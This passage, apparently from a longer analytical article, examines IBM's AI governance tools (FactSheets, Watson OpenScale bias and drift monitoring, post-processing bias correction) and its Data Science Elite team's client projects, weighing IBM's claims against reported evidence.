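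| Validator | Where might it do poorly? | Applicants under 25, because the test included only nine |
| Operations engineer | How is it doing in production? | Approval ratio 0.78 after six months; returned to the data scientist |

Software can fill in the ratios, but a person has to write down the model's purpose and weaknesses. The record is most useful when something goes wrong. A new employee could see from this one that the bank knew about the bias in its data, how it responded, and when the problem came back.

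### Who checks the label?

Dobrin compared FactSheets to nutrition labels. Companies fill in both themselves, but the law fixes what a food label must list and in what units, and a regulator can test the food. FactSheets had neither safeguard. Arnold and colleagues modeled them on the "supplier's declaration of conformity", in which a manufacturer reports its own tests of its own product. They wanted FactSheets to be voluntary at first and thought outside certification might follow, probably only for the highest-stakes uses. One of their proposed questions is whether any third party has tested the service, but a supplier can answer some of the others with "Proprietary".

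They warned that a supplier free to choose its own tests may pick conditions that make its service look good, and wrote that the tests should therefore be standardized. But Richards and colleagues later concluded that "one size does not fit all" and told each organization to design its own templates. In a regulated industry a FactSheet might run to more than 100 pages, while a startup's might give little more than a model's purpose, inputs and outputs. This flexibility makes FactSheets more useful inside a company but makes it harder for a customer to compare two models the way nutrition labels let shoppers compare foods.

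It's also unclear who FactSheets were meant for. In *A Human-Centered Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets*, Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues named loan applicants among the possible readers and said the same method would work for them. In Datanami's *A Nutrition Label for AI*, Dobrin said that FactSheets would build trust among the consumers a model affects. But he conceded that the documents IBM's product generated were meant for data scientists, regulators and experienced analysts, and were a little beyond an ordinary business user. A rejected loan applicant would have had even more trouble with them.

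The Next Web's *Why IBM's AI Fact Sheets should be the industry standard* (2020) appeared on the day of IBM's announcement and called the idea so good that it was a wonder nobody had thought of it earlier. The article sensibly argued that without a standard way to describe models, the one with the best marketing will probably beat the best one. But nobody could buy the product yet, and the article quoted much of its explanation from IBM and did not discuss who would check the entries.

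### Watson OpenScale

OpenScale monitored models after deployment. IBM's *AIシステムにおける透明性と信頼の構築* (2019), a Japanese article whose title means roughly "building transparency and trust in AI systems", describes how. The service stored each model's inputs and outputs, and every hour it calculated the disparate impact for groups the customer had chosen. In IBM's example, an insurance model gave favorable outcomes to 52 percent of people aged 18 to 24 and 70 percent of people aged 25 to 75. The ratio of 0.74 was below the threshold of 0.8, so the service raised an alert. IBM justified the threshold by claiming that American case law and guidelines treat that ratio as fair, a misreading that Watkins and colleagues later criticized.

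OpenScale needed cases with known correct answers to measure accuracy. A bank has to wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have. IBM later added a drift monitor that didn't need these answers. It detected incoming data unlike the training data and estimated how much accuracy had fallen. Such a monitor would detect a large increase in self-employed applicants, but it could easily miss the effect of a recession in which applicants look the same on paper and repay less often.

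In the Japanese article, IBM's engineers also gave changing data as the reason for monitoring. On Smart Talks with IBM, Dobrin said the reason was that a deployed model keeps learning by itself, but most models don't. If the loan model got worse because of what it learned after deployment, the bank could stop the learning, but if the model is fixed, the bank has to collect new data and retrain it.

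OpenScale explained single decisions in two ways. One used LIME, a published technique that repeatedly makes slight changes to a customer's details and measures how the model's output changes. For a rejected insurance claim, it might show that a new policy and frequent earlier claims counted against the customer. The other found the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, such as holding the policy for two or three years and making few claims, which gave the customer something to act on. Neither kind of explanation shows whether those details should have affected the decision.

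LIME explains a model's predictions from its inputs and outputs, without examining its layers, which is why OpenScale could use it on other companies' models. Dobrin described it incorrectly to Datanami, saying that it approximates a neural network layer by layer and loses confidence as it goes deeper, and that IBM's new algorithms did better. He gave sounder practical advice in the same interview, saying he often talked customers out of deep learning when a simpler model was nearly as accurate, because it would be cheaper to run and easier to explain.

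### Correcting bias without retraining

OpenScale's boldest feature corrected biased outputs while leaving the model itself alone. Lohia, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2018), in *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness*, set out the algorithm that IBM cited for it. Applied to the loan model, it works like this:

1. Take a sample of female applicants and have the model score each one twice, once as a woman and once as a man.
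2. Mark the women whose scores rise most. Mark only as many as it takes to bring the approval ratio for the whole sample into the range from 0.8 to 1.25.
3. Train a second, simple model to recognize women like those.
4. When it recognizes a new applicant, give her the decision she would have received as a man. Leave all other decisions unchanged.

If the cut-off is 85 percent, a woman who scores 80 percent but would score 88 percent as a man now gets the loan. The second model saves the bank from paying to score every applicant twice, and step 2 prevents overcorrection. In IBM's insurance example, the correction raised the rate of favorable outcomes for young customers from 52 to 65 percent. A company could check the effect on a dashboard before deciding whether to use the corrected outputs in its applications.

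Lohia and colleagues tested the method on six tasks, using the same three datasets as the AIF360 tests and two protected characteristics in each. The method consistently reduced both the gap between groups and the number of people whose outcome depended on their sex, race or age, with very little loss of accuracy. An older method closed the gap between groups further in five of the six tasks, but sometimes treated similar individuals less consistently.

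The published algorithm works only if the model uses the applicant's sex as an input, which is a serious limitation for lenders. If the model doesn't, both scores in step 1 are identical and the algorithm corrects nothing, even if the model penalizes women for gaps in employment. Correcting decisions this way also means using an applicant's sex to decide on her loan, which may break American credit law. A bank in that position would do better to retrain its model.

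### Where the tools stand now

In November 2023, more than a year after Dobrin left, IBM announced watsonx.governance, a product for managing AI models from IBM and other suppliers. It included FactSheets and OpenScale's monitoring. The sales pitch had hardly changed. FedScoop's *IBM envisions government, private sector uses for new AI ‘nutrition label’ tool* reported that the product would give "nutrition label"-like detail about where a model gets the information for its outputs. IBM was now also selling to companies worried about generative AI. An approval ratio is little use for generative AI tasks such as drafting letters, which don't involve approving or rejecting anyone.

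IBM gave AIF360 to the Linux Foundation's AI foundation in 2020. It remains free, open-source software that depends on volunteers and sponsors to maintain it. This dependence is a common weakness in the field. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025) examined 50 open-source fairness projects and found that some were much better maintained than others. A bank that builds its checks on such a toolkit should find out who still maintains it.

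## From pilot to governed production

In 2018, Dobrin thought companies were failing with AI because they hired data scientists without a strategy or a way to use the finished models. In the March launch post, he contrasted data science in a large company with contests on Kaggle, a website where the most accurate model wins a prize. Kaggle gives contestants a question and a dataset, but a company has to come up with both, and even an accurate model earns nothing until someone uses it.

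SiliconANGLE cited an MIT Sloan survey of 3,000 business leaders in which 85 percent believed AI gave a competitive advantage, but only about one in five had pursued AI. Dobrin sorted the Data Science Elite team's clients into mature, nascent and aspiring, and promised the least experienced the most help. He valued IBM's free work at up to $200,000 per client.

### How the Data Science Elite team worked

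By December 2019 the team had settled on a standard method, which Dobrin described to VentureBeat:

1. IBM and the client's chief technology officer agree on a problem and on how much of it the project will cover.
2. In a workshop lasting a day or two, the team meets the client's own experts, discusses what better decisions would be worth, and checks that the client has enough good data.
3. In the first sprint, a short stretch of work with a fixed goal, engineers collect the data and turn them into features. These are the individual facts a model uses, such as a borrower's debts as a share of income.
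4. In the second sprint, they improve the features and build a first model.
5. In the third, they tune the model, check that it does what the client needs, and deploy it as an API.
6. Throughout the project, designers work on the charts and screens that will show employees the model's output.
7. The client takes over, hires IBM's services staff, or agrees to a "Build", in which IBM pays half the cost of another 12 weeks.

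The service was free, but it took up a lot of the client's time. Dobrin told TechTarget that he typically sent three or four people, and that the client had to provide as many of its own, along with the hardware. The client's people soon outnumbered IBM's by three or four to one, which he took as a sign that the work was valuable. He told DataIQ that clients' employees also picked up the skills by working alongside his team.

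Two of the steps came from problems on earlier projects. IBM introduced the workshop after some 12-week projects took twice as long because clients' data wasn't ready. The team also learned to bring in designers earlier, after putting dashboards together hastily at the end of projects. Dobrin said James Fisher, an oil and gas company, found the charts for predicting failures in transmission lines one of the more valuable parts of its project.

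IBM's figures for the team show rapid growth but are not entirely consistent. Computer Weekly's *IBM sets up no-fee Data Science Elite team* reported that the team had 30 people and about 50 clients at its launch in March 2018, and that IBM expected it to grow to 200 people over the next few years. TechTarget's interview from the same year refers to just over 30 customers. By December 2019 the team had about 100 people and had completed 130 projects at 115 companies, so at most 15 companies had more than one project. The others may have learned to manage alone, as Dobrin intended, started paying IBM, or lost interest.

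The promised length of a project also kept changing. At the launch, IBM aimed to deliver three or four pieces of work in two to three weeks, according to BigDATAwire's *IBM Launches New Cloud for Data Science and Engineering* (2018). Dobrin then told TechTarget that projects took up to 90 days, and by December 2019 IBM was quoting four to six weeks. But the two successful projects whose length VentureBeat reported, including the one for James Fisher, each took eight weeks.

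### Nedbank's cash machines and fraud alarms

Nedbank, one of the team's first clients, wanted to predict which cash machines were about to fail and decide which to repair first. Three of its managers told IBM to prioritize the most valuable machines, and IBM built a model that did. Other departments then objected. Traffic in Johannesburg was so bad that the bank spent far more on truck drivers than it could gain by repairing the most valuable machines first.

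If the busiest machine were two hours away and three quieter ones were nearby, ten minutes apart, the model would send the driver to the busiest one first, although the bank would save money by having the other three repaired first. IBM had built what the managers asked for, but they had asked for the wrong thing. Dobrin concluded that the people who do the work have to be involved, not only managers two or three levels above them. VentureBeat did not report whether IBM rebuilt the model.

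The second project went better because IBM questioned the request. Nedbank's rule-based fraud detection blocked so many legitimate payments that customers were getting upset. Executives asked IBM to replace it with AI. Dobrin's team asked why they would replace something that worked, and set out to reduce the false alarms instead. One way to do this is to have a model score only the payments the rules flag and release those that look harmless.

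Dobrin said false alarms fell by "orders of magnitude", which would mean at least a hundredfold, but he gave no figure for the fraud caught. The drop is impressive only if the bank still caught the fraud, because a bank that never blocked a payment would have no false alarms. In March 2020 Guy Taylor, Nedbank's head of data, told a conference that an anti-fraud project had prevented fraudulent transactions worth 137 million rand in six months, as de Villiers (2020) reported in *AI is all about the value, not the model*. The article does not mention IBM, so Taylor may have meant a different project.

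Taylor's talk is better evidence for Dobrin's diagnosis than for IBM's results. Taylor said the industry had solved many of the technical problems of deploying AI, but that getting value from it was much harder. He also thought practical ideas came from employees "on the ground" rather than top executives, which is close to the lesson Dobrin drew from the cash machines.

### What IBM meant by "production"

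Rob Thomas, the IBM executive who oversaw the team, told VentureBeat that a client would have "a great AI success story and a model in production" within four to six weeks. In most cases, though, IBM stopped before connecting the API to the client's applications, so the model was not yet informing any business decisions.

For the loan model, this would leave the bank with an API that could score any applicant, but no software to send it applicants. The bank would still have to change its application system, train its loan officers, and decide what to do when the API was down. Dobrin was more careful than Rob Thomas. He told TechTarget that his team would "just deliver an API" and referred clients who wanted more to IBM's services organization.

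Another member of the team, the engineer John Thomas, had set a higher standard in September 2018, when he told SiliconANGLE that putting a model into operation meant deploying it, integrating it into the company's processes, and monitoring it over time. By that standard, most of the team's projects ended after the first stage.

Accounts of IBM's project with the marketing agency Wunderman Thompson differed widely. The agency had data with 17,000 features and wanted to predict which people would respond to a campaign. In SiliconANGLE's *Mobile app offers single source of truth for IBM executives* (2019), Dobrin said the agency had struggled with the problem for eight years and that his team had solved it in two months with AutoAI, an IBM tool that automates much of model building. He told VentureBeat that the agency had turned the result into a product it was selling "literally the next day".

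Adam Woods, the agency's chief technology officer, was more cautious. In an IBM press release from the same month, republished by MarTech Series as *IBM Data Science Elite Team Helps Propel IBM to #1*, he described building a proof of concept and said the agency was "working aggressively" to get it into production. IBM's 2021 case study *Wunderman Thompson* also calls the result of the eight weeks a proof of concept. The agency could have been selling campaigns based on the new models while its engineers were still building the permanent system, but that would be a much smaller achievement than Dobrin's version suggests.

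The models themselves seem to have been better. IBM's case study reports that an average rate rose from 0.56 to 1.44 percent, an increase of 157 percent, although Woods had put the improvement at 200 percent or more. The case study doesn't define the rate, but if it means the share of people who responded, a mailing to 10,000 people would get 144 responses instead of 56.

John Thomas said the team judged itself by adoption, not revenue. It asked whether the model was useful to the business and whether the client saw value in going further. A client who saw value in going further was also a sales prospect, since IBM was counting on satisfied clients to buy its cloud and other services. In its press release, IBM credited the team with helping to make it first in the world in AI revenue. A better test would be how many of the 130 models were still informing decisions a year later, which neither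 the press release nor VentureBeat reported.

### Dobrin's levels of governance

A model can drift or turn out to be biased even after a company has fully integrated it. In June 2019 Dobrin told SiliconANGLE that his team was leading an effort across IBM to fit AI into clients' "CI/CD pipelines", the automated systems that test and release software whenever a programmer changes it. These systems can block the release of a model that fails a test. In 2022 he outlined to Hyperight a scale with this kind of automation at the top. IBM has described the scale at greater length.

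Suppose a retailer uses a model to score job applicants, and recruiters interview only those above a cut-off. The retailer requires the pass rate for women to be at least 0.8 times the rate for men.

| Level | What the company has | What it means for the hiring model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No common policies; each team uses its own tools | The developers may never compare men's and women's scores, and nobody else would know |
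| 1 | Policies without enforcement | A policy requires a bias test, but a team in a hurry can skip it |
| 2 | Common measures and a monitoring tool | The tool shows that 30 percent of men and 21 percent of women pass, a ratio of 0.70 |
| 3 | One catalog of all data, models, code and test results | Staff trace the gap to a version that learned from warehouse jobs, where most past hires were men |
| 4 | Automatic recording of those facts | Developers no longer have to write down how they built and tested each version |
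| 5 | Automatic enforcement of policies | Software blocks any new version with a ratio below 0.8 |

IBM argues that moving up the scale also makes a company more productive. It warns that at level 0, ten times as many data scientists won't produce ten times as much, which restates Dobrin's 2018 complaint. Automatic recording would certainly save developers some paperwork, but IBM gives no data for the "exponential increase in productivity" it says companies start to see at level 4.

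Software at level 5 can enforce any rule that someone has stated precisely enough. It can check that the ratio is above the limit, that the data came from an approved source, and that a validator has signed off. But people first have to agree on what the company wants from its models, including whether 0.8 is the right limit and which groups to compare. Dobrin told DataIQ that a central team should set such guardrails together with the business units, so that nothing came from an "ivory tower".

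A company can also automate every check and still have a model built for the wrong goal. If the hiring model predicts whom managers would have hired in the past, it may meet the 0.8 limit and still favor people who interview well over people who do the job well. Nedbank's repair model could have passed every check at level 5, with accurate predictions and complete records, because the mistake was in the managers' instructions.

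Dobrin called level 5 "fully automated", but in IBM's longer description, people can use the time they save to examine the riskiest areas by hand. IBM has taken the same approach to hiring. *Create a bias-aware AI recruitment workflow with CUGA*, a tutorial for developers by Mangal and Agarwalla, combines automated bias controls with checkpoints for human review.

After Dobrin left IBM, the company reused most of the scale in a December 2023 five-phase model for adopting generative AI, although the single catalog no longer had a level of its own. IBM's governance software now includes an inventory of models, data and AI agents with automated approval workflows. IBM promotes this as a way to enforce policy from the start of a project, which is close to level 5 of the scale.

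Dobrin had been less prescriptive in an IBM-sponsored interview in December 2021. He said it was "really hard" to tell someone how to do AI governance and that "the best way to learn is to do", according to Emerj's *Getting Started with Enterprise AI Governance with IBM’s Chief AI Officer*. He wanted technology that could assess a model's privacy, robustness, fairness and explainability "in context". Emerj's accompanying guide gives a sensible example of why context matters: a company might monitor bias differently in a model that scores credit applications than in one that recommends products. The guide also advises companies to begin with data governance and not to wait for a perfect system.

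### A retailer and a bank

Dobrin's main example of governance in practice was a North American retail chain he didn't name. Its managers asked whether its hiring models were biased by sex or age, and how to keep the models within limits as the data changed. He told Hyperight that IBM used guidelines and templates to identify "dozens of use cases" and helped the company prioritize and implement them. He said the retailer was now monitoring its hiring for bias, but he didn't say whether IBM had found any or how much it had fallen. Without those details or the company's name, outsiders can't check the result.

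*Case Study*, a summary on casestudies.com, describes what may be the same client. This "Major U.S. Company" had more than 1,000 data scientists and hundreds of models in production when it hired IBM to deal with bias and drift in its hiring models. If it is the same client, the example doesn't support Dobrin's later argument that a lack of trust keeps companies from adopting AI, because the company had already adopted a great deal of AI before it added governance.

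Jacob Kosoff, head of model risk management at Regions Bank in Alabama, told American Banker in early 2020 that the bank had set up strong testing programs before it deployed any AI. When a business unit decided it needed a model, Kosoff's group got involved early and even coached managers on how to question vendors. The group tested every model for accuracy and fairness before production and kept monitoring it afterwards. Kosoff warned that this monitoring might take more time than people expected.

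Regions worked with the Data Science Elite team and used IBM's software to detect drift, but its checks depended heavily on its own people. In an account published by IBM, the bank lists an internal oversight team, risk managers, auditors and government regulators. American regulators issued guidance in 2011 telling banks to have their models independently validated, so Regions had reasons to govern its AI that many retailers lacked. Chun Schiros, Regions' head of data science, told Corinium that the bank's checks begin with defining what a model should predict. If Nedbank's repair project had included such a check, with the right people present, it might have caught the mistake.

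Most of the evidence from Regions is still the bank's own account of itself. The Kansas City Fed's *Model Risk Management (External Version)*, which appears to come from Kosoff's group, contains one of the few figures. The group was on track to complete at least 95 percent of its scheduled validations by the end of 2021. This suggests that the checks were being done, but it doesn't show how often they stopped a bad model.

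### IBM's small teams in 2026

In 2026, IBM was still sending small teams to rescue pilot projects. In May, Mohamad Ali, the head of IBM Consulting, announced "Forward Deployed Units" in *A New Way to Make AI Actually Work in the Real World* (2026). Each unit has a few senior consultants and engineers who direct AI agents that write, test and document code. Ali claims that six people can do the work of 30 this way, and names Nestlé, Heineken, Riyadh Air and the education company Pearson as clients moving from pilots to production.

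Ali's diagnosis is much like Dobrin's in 2018. He writes that companies have plenty of money and experiments but still struggle to deploy AI quickly, and he blames their "operating model", not the technology. The Data Science Elite team usually left once the API was running. The main change is that the new units are supposed to integrate a system into the client's daily work and keep tuning it after launch, which would close the gap in Rob Thomas's promise.

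But Ali was announcing a service that IBM sells, and he gives no figures for how many pilots reach production, with or without IBM's help. A consulting firm also has an interest in blaming organizational problems, because it sells help with them. In the IBM Institute for Business Value's 2025 survey, more than half of executives named concerns such as ethics or trust as a barrier, but the survey doesn't show which pilots stalled or why. Ali lists governance requirements, along with fragmented data and complex systems, as difficulties to overcome, whereas Dobrin had told Emerj that good governance would speed companies up.
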